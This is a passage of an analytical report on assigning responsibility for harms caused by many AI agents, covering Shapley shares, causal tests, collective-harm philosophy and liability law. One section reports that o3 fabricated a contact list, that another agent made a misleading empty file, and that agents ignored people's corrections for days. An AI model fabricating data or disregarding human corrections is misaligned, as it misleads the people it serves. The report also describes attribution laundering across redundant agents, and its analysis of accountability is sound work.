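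The best reply is to make v causal. If v(S) is the harm that would follow from *setting* the actions of the agents outside S to their substitutes, then every marginal contribution is the effect of an intervention, and the Shapley value is an average of these effects. *MACIE* (Weinberg, 2025) combines interventions with the Shapley value for this purpose. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* goes further by starting from a single recorded failure.

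In its main example, a clinician followed an AI's advice to ventilate a simulated patient, and the treatment failed. Giving drugs to raise the patient's blood pressure instead would have had an 82% chance of success. About 54% of this effect came through the patient's condition and 46% through what the clinician and the AI would have done afterwards. The researchers used the Shapley value only to divide the 46% between the clinician and the AI. Without it, their separate effects didn't add up to their joint effect, and in other simulated cases the discrepancy reached 95%. The researchers suggest that a clinician who couldn't have foreseen the AI's reactions should bear 73.5% of the blame. The shares here divide a quantity that is causal from the start, but they depend on its assumptions about hidden common causes and random draws, which the researchers acknowledge are often false in practice.

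A causal v answers the objection about prediction, but it doesn't make the Shapley value a test of actual causation. In the example of Suzy and Billy, either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so v is 1 for each of them and 1 for both together. Whoever is added first contributes the full 1, so each gets half when we average over the two orders. Every counterfactual in this calculation is correct, yet Billy gets half the responsibility for breaking a bottle that his rock never touched. The enemy who poisoned the emptied canteen would likewise get half the responsibility for the traveller's death.

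It therefore makes more sense to first decide who was a cause, for example with the modified Halpern–Pearl definition, and then divide the harm only among those agents. Suzy would then pay for the whole bottle. The sellers' shares would not change, because all 80 are part of a cause. Each would still owe 1/80 of the cost of a crash it could not have prevented.

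## Harms that no single agent caused

A seller asked to pay an equal share of the damage might fairly object that splitting the bill raises money without showing that the seller did anything. Whether the investigator can show that depends on why they can't name a culprit.

### Diffuse causation

In their report for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues list three reasons why an investigator may fail to establish which agent caused an outcome.

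| Problem | What the investigator has | Is there a decisive step? |
|---|---|---|
| traceability | an incomplete or fragmented record | perhaps, but the record may not show it |
| classification | a complete record | yes, but it is hard to identify |
| diffuse causation | a complete record | no, because the harm came from many individually reasonable actions |

They hold that better record-keeping would solve the problems of traceability and classification, but that harm with diffuse causes can be attributed only to the participating agents as a group. This seems too optimistic about classification, because Chen and colleagues' methods often missed the decisive step even with complete logs.

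A harm that involves many agents can still depend on one agent's error. Reid and colleagues describe a public experiment from 2025, the AI Village, in which OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. Another agent, asked to look the list up, created an empty file with a name that suggested it contained the list. Four agents then spent four days searching for the contacts, although people repeatedly told them that the list didn't exist. The search probably wouldn't have happened if o3 hadn't invented the list, so the invention is a good candidate for a decisive error.

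The definition of diffuse causation combines two conditions, and either can hold without the other. If exactly 60 agents sell, every sale is decisive, even though every sale may be reasonable. If 80 agents sell and all of them exceed a legal limit, no sale is decisive and none is reasonable. The number of sales determines whether any agent passes the but-for test, while the reasonableness of each sale matters mostly for blame and liability.

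### How much of the harm depends on the group

Someone could also create a harm with no decisive step on purpose. Sardianos and colleagues call this attribution laundering: an operator spreads a harmful act across redundant agents until none of them is a but-for cause. Their HANSARD design includes a number intended to expose it, the synergy residual. Let D(S) be the drop in the probability of harm when a replay suppresses all the agents in S at once, and let A be the set of all agents. Then

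synergy residual = [D(A) − sum of D({i}) over every agent i] / D(A).

On the day with 80 sales, suppressing every agent prevents the crash, so D(A) is 1. Suppressing any one agent changes nothing, so the residual is (1 − 0)/1 = 1, the highest possible value. If exactly 60 agents had sold, suppressing any one of them would have prevented the crash. The individual effects would then sum to 60, and the residual would be (1 − 60)/1 = −59. One more sale would raise the residual from −59 to 1.

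Sardianos and colleagues warn against reading 1 minus the residual as the share of the harm that individuals caused. With 60 sellers, that share would be 6,000%. The residual also doesn't measure coordination or influence, since the sellers never communicate and still score 1. It doesn't show intent either. Engineers often install interchangeable agents so that a service keeps running when one fails, and a harm caused by such a system could produce the same high residual as laundering.

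Sardianos and colleagues haven't studied cases where some agents are redundant and others aren't, and it's easy to construct one where the residual is ambiguous. Suppose the 80 sales all have to pass through one broker's program. Suppressing the broker prevents the crash and suppressing any one seller doesn't, so the residual is (1 − 1)/1 = 0. It would also be 0 if one large agent had caused the crash alone, so an investigator who saw only the residual couldn't tell the two cases apart.

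HANSARD also limits what an investigator may conclude from each kind of evidence. Correlations in a log, which would include Granger test results, may only suggest hypotheses. Claiming causation requires replays based on a sealed record, and naming the responsible person or firm requires matching records from independent organisations. The operator has to arrange all this before anything goes wrong. Nobody has yet calibrated the residual against cases with known causes.

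The residual doesn't identify which agents form the group. George, Guenov and colleagues (2026), in *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps*, tackle that problem for robots and pedestrians moving on a grid. They measure how far a group restricts another agent's movement:

group responsibility = (moves available if the group had behaved as expected − moves actually available) / moves available if the group had behaved as expected.

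In the simulations, the expected behaviour is to stay still. In one scene, a robot and a pedestrian block the same two moves of a second pedestrian. If either had stayed still, the other would still have blocked both moves, so each scores 0 individually. If the second pedestrian has 10 moves left and would have had 12 had both stayed still, the pair scores 2/12, or 17%. The robot restricts three of the scene's seven pedestrians under the individual measure and all seven under the group measure.

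George and colleagues' algorithm tests single agents first, then pairs, then larger groups, looking for the smallest groups that make a difference. This avoids what they call a responsibility glut, in which everyone nearby is held responsible. The search works with eight agents on a grid. Among the 80 sellers, however, the smallest group that could have prevented the crash has 21 members, and the algorithm would have to reject about five quintillion smaller groups before testing one of that size. An investigator who knows that the sellers are interchangeable can skip the search, but real trading programs differ in size and in what they respond to.

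### Does it follow that nobody is responsible?

Finding a group that caused a harm doesn't settle whether any member is responsible for it. The argument that nobody is can be set out in five steps:

1. An agent is responsible for a harm only if its act made a difference to the harm.
2. In a case of diffuse causation, no agent's act made a difference.
3. So no agent is individually responsible.
4. A collection of agents with no shared plan and no way of making decisions can't be responsible as a group.
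5. So nobody is responsible.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit argued against step 1 with two cases about torturers, which McMahan (2021) restates. Each Traditional Torturer gives a single victim many electric shocks that the victim can't feel individually but that together cause great suffering. Each of a thousand Harmless Torturers instead has a button that gives each of a thousand victims an imperceptible shock for eight hours. When all of them press their buttons, the victims are in agony, but no torturer has made any victim's pain noticeably worse.

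If step 1 were true, the Harmless Torturers would have done nothing wrong, which is very hard to believe. Parfit concluded that an act that harms nobody by itself can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. This is a strong reply to step 1, but applying it to the sellers takes some care. The torturers know what the others are doing and have no good reason to press the button, whereas a seller may have had a good reason to sell and no idea how many others would do the same.

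Shelly Kagan's *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) assesses each act individually, but by its expected effect rather than its actual effect. Suppose a butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens whenever customers have bought 25. Most purchases change nothing, but each has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 birds, so on average one purchase leads to one chicken's death. Shrader-Frechette (1987) had already argued that probabilistic risk assessment handles allegedly imperceptible harms better than Parfit's account does.

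The crash also has a trigger, the sixtieth sale. Suppose the crash costs other people $80 million, and a seller expects each of the other 99 agents to sell independently with the same probability.

| Chance that each other agent sells | Chance that this sale is decisive | Expected cost of this sale |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 8.1% | $6.5 million |
| 80% | 0.00017% | about $140 |

Under Kagan's approach, a sale that saves the seller $1,000 is wrong in the first row and permissible in the second, where the crash is nearly certain. An equal share of the damage would be $1 million in a crash with 80 sellers, so the expected cost can be far above or below an equal share. The tiny expected cost in the second row depends on the seller being sure about the 80%. If the seller thinks there is even a 1% chance that the true figure is 60%, the expected cost rises to about $65,000. Real sellers are rarely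 that sure, so Kagan's reply is stronger than the second row suggests.

Kagan also argues that imperceptible harms must have triggers. If we add the shocks one at a time and ask a victim after each one how much it hurts, the answer has to change at some point, and the shock that changes it has made a difference. Julia Nefsky disputed this in *Consequentialism and the Problem of Collective Harm* (2011). Pain may be vague in the way a heap of sand is, where no single grain turns a few grains into a heap. A change in what the victim reports also doesn't prove that the last shock changed how the pain felt.

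Nefsky's objection doesn't affect the crash, because the price either falls below the floor or it doesn't. It matters more for gradual harms, such as a slow loss of trust in online reviews. An analyst can always choose a threshold for such a harm, and this report's definition of harm requires one, but then the trigger exists only because the analyst chose it.

In later work, Nefsky also rejects step 1. On her view, an act can help to bring about an outcome without making a difference to it, as long as the outcome might still have failed to occur, when the agent acted, because there were too few such acts. The sellers meet this condition if there was a real chance that fewer than 60 of them would sell. Saying that each seller helped seems the most natural description of what they did, and it fits the NESS test's result that each sale was a cause. Whether a seller deserves blame is a separate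 question.

Step 5 wouldn't follow even if steps 1 to 4 were all true, because those steps cover only the agents in the population. The developer of a language model that many sellers used might still have made a difference, and so might an exchange that could have paused trading but chose not to.

### Procedures that leave one agent responsible

Designers could try to arrange decisions so that every harm has exactly one responsible agent, instead of looking for one afterward. Naumov and Tao (2025) studied what this requires in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*. They count an agent as responsible for an outcome if, at some point, it could have prevented the outcome whatever the others did. Responsibility is diffused when two or more agents meet this condition. Despite the similar name, this is nearly the opposite of diffuse causation, in which no agent could have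 prevented the harm alone.

The main example is the American procedure for passing laws. Suppose Congress passes a bill, the President vetoes it, and Congress fails to override the veto. The President could have signed the bill and Congress could have overridden the veto, so both are responsible for the bill's failure, and each can blame the other.

Naumov and Tao proved that when agents act in turn and know all the earlier moves, a procedure can rule out diffusion of responsibility only if it is an *elected dictatorship*. In such a procedure, however the process goes, it reaches a point where one agent alone can choose any of the possible outcomes. With only two agents, one of them must have that power from the start.

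The theorem does not cover secret ballots because voters act without knowing each other's choices. Naumov and Tao give a majority vote by paper ballot as a procedure with neither diffusion nor a dictator. But with three or more voters, no voter can guarantee a result alone, so the vote avoids diffusion by leaving nobody responsible for the result.

Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, call it a responsibility gap when no single agent could have prevented a harm. In many American states, a prisoner on death row receives clemency only if both a board and the governor support it. If both refuse and the prisoner turns out to be innocent, neither counts as responsible, because neither could have saved the prisoner alone. The gap remains if they decide in turn, because the board, which goes first, can't guarantee clemency, and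 the governor can't overrule the board's refusal.

In other cases, the order of decisions helps. Jiang and Naumov imagine a dance team that must send a woman and a man in matching colours to an opening ceremony. If Ann and her two male teammates choose their costumes separately, nobody can guarantee a match. If Ann chooses last, after seeing the men's costumes, she can always match one of them, so she alone is responsible for a failure. But no easy general test exists for finding such an order. When a compact formula describes the procedure, checking whether a given order avoids diffusion is at least as hard as any NP-complete problem, and checking for gaps is probably harder.

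By this standard, the sellers always leave a gap. Even on a day with exactly 60 sales, no seller could have guaranteed by holding that the floor would hold, because the other 99 agents were free to sell. Under the but-for test, by contrast, all 60 sales are decisive, because the test keeps the others' actual behaviour fixed. An exchange that could halt trading after the first step could close the gap, since at most 50 agents can sell by then. It would be the only party able to guarantee the floor, but it would also have power over everyone's trades, and one bad decision could affect the whole market.

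### The Accountability Horizon

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, go further and argue that once AI agents are autonomous enough, no legitimate division of responsibility among individuals exists. They require a division to satisfy four axioms for every type of outcome:

- Attributability: an agent has a share only if its action changes the probability of the outcome.
- Foreseeability: an agent's share can't exceed the probability of the outcome, given its action and what it knew.
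- Non-vacuity: at least one agent has a share of at least τ, a minimum chosen in advance.
- Completeness: the shares add up to 1.

They measure an AI agent's autonomy by multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1: how often it acts outside what its human supervisor would approve, and how far its beliefs are independent of the supervisor's. The theorem also requires a feedback cycle that includes both people and AI agents, such as a doctor who acts on a program's advice and whose decisions then change the program's next recommendation. Let Λ be the lowest autonomy of any AI agent in such a cycle, and n the number of members in the smallest one. According to the theorem, the four axioms conflict whenever

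Λ > 1 − 1/n.

The proof considers outcomes that depend only on the members of the cycle. By attributability, only those members can have shares of responsibility for such an outcome. No member can foresee it with a probability above 1 − Λ, where Λ is the level of autonomy, because the other members are too unpredictable. The shares of the n members therefore add up to at most n(1 − Λ), which is less than 1 when autonomy is above the threshold. In the paper's trading example, the smallest cycle has three members and the threshold is 0.667. With an autonomy of 0.621, the shares can total up to 1.137, which is enough to cover all the responsibility. With an autonomy of 0.7, they can total at most 0.9, so at least a tenth of the responsibility is not assigned to anyone.

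This conflict disappears if we drop completeness, because each agent can then have a share up to the limit of its foresight, with the rest left unassigned. Tibebu and Shemtaga reply that weakening completeness doesn't remove the impossibility. If the shares must add up to at least γ, the autonomy threshold becomes 1 − γ/n. For a cycle of three agents and a γ of 0.5, it rises from 0.667 to 0.833. But as γ approaches 0, the threshold approaches 1, which autonomy can't exceed. Without completeness, only non-vacuity, which requires some agent to have a share of at least τ, can still cause a conflict. Their bound guarantees one only when autonomy Λ exceeds 1 − τ, or 0.9 if τ is 0.1.

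The bound on foresight is also doubtful. In the appendix, the limit on what an agent can foresee includes the outcome's ordinary frequency, but the final bound leaves it out. If a kind of crash happens on 40% of days, anyone who knows this can give it a probability of 0.4 on any given day, however unpredictable the programs are. Three agents' shares could then total 1.2, so the contradiction no longer follows.

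The axioms can also conflict without autonomous machines or feedback. Suppose a driver takes a risk that has a 10% chance of killing someone, and it does. Foreseeability limits the driver's share to 10%. If nobody else affected the outcome, the other 90% of the responsibility is assigned to no one, although the driver plainly caused the death. The axioms also conflict in the case of the sellers. With the news and everyone else's behaviour held fixed, none of the 80 sales changes the probability of a crash, so attributability gives every seller a share of 0, while completeness requires the shares to total 1. Tibebu and Shemtaga base attributability on the NESS test, which every seller passes, but their formula is closer to the but-for test.

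They also generated 3,000 random systems and found that the unassigned share was positive exactly where the theorem predicts. Because they calculated that share from the theorem's own formula, the result shows only that the program was consistent with the mathematics, as they acknowledge. The paper usefully points out that if we limit people's responsibility to what they could foresee, we may have to give up completeness and accept that some responsibility belongs to nobody.

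### How courts handle harms without a single culprit

Tibebu and Shemtaga defend completeness partly by claiming that the law has consistently rejected partial allocation. They cite joint and several liability, under which each of several wrongdoers can be liable for all of an indivisible harm. The claimant can collect everything from one of them, who can then seek contributions from the others. If the 80 sellers' operators were jointly and severally liable for the $80 million crash and 60 of them were bankrupt, the other 20 would have to cover the full amount. This protects the claimant well, but the liabilities still don't add up to 1, because each operator is liable for 100%.

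Under the rule, the claimant doesn't have to divide the harm among the defendants, but usually still has to prove that each one breached a duty and that the breach was a cause of the harm. Causation may be possible to prove against the sellers, since courts have long been willing to treat each of two fires as a cause when either alone would have done the damage. Breach is harder to prove, because diffuse causation by definition involves actions that are individually reasonable. Defendants who agreed on a common plan can be liable for one another's acts, but reading the same news feed doesn't count as an agreement.

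Market-share liability goes further and doesn't require proof of which defendant harmed the claimant. The California Supreme Court introduced it in 1980 in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories*. Judith Sindell alleged that she had developed cancer because her mother took DES, a drug prescribed to prevent miscarriage. About 200 companies had made DES, and she couldn't find out which one had made her mother's pills. The court held that if she sued the makers of a substantial share of the DES sold, each would be liable in proportion to its share of the market unless it proved that it hadn't made those pills.

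Sindell still had to prove that DES had caused her cancer and that the makers were legally at fault. The rule also depended on the makers having sold essentially the same product, and on it not being her fault that she couldn't identify the right maker. In 1988, the same court held in *Brown v. Superior Court* that each maker owes only its own share. A claimant who sues makers with 70% of the market can therefore recover at most 70% of her damages, a kind of partial allocation that the law has supposedly rejected.

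Under market-share liability, each operator would pay $1 million, the same as its Shapley share, and if 60 were bankrupt, the claimant would recover only $20 million. But the reasoning behind *Sindell* doesn't fit the sellers. One company had made the pills that Sindell's mother took, and the records that would have identified it were missing. In Reid and colleagues' terms, that is a traceability problem. The crash has no unidentified culprit, because the log shows every sale.

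Market-share liability fits better when AI agents share credentials. Suppose 80 agents run by different firms use one service account, one of them leaks a confidential file, and the log identifies only the account. A court could divide the damages by how much each firm used the account. It would first have to decide whether the agents posed similar enough risks, because two copies of the same model can pose very different risks if they have different instructions and tools. Many American courts have refused to extend market-share liability beyond DES, often because the products weren't interchangeable. Proper identity records would avoid the problem, and Reid and colleagues recommend giving each running agent its own identifier, linked to a named owner.

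Records aren't enough to settle who pays for a diffuse harm, so operators would probably have to agree on that in advance. Reid and colleagues suggest that organisations whose agents share an environment adopt common rules, which can cover how to allocate liability. An exchange could make such rules a condition of trading, for instance by requiring every operator to pay into a compensation fund in proportion to its sales. A claimant would then need to prove the loss and its connection to the crash, but not that any operator was at fault. There may be nobody to collect the money on the open internet, where no authority can impose such a condition and one operator can pose as many.
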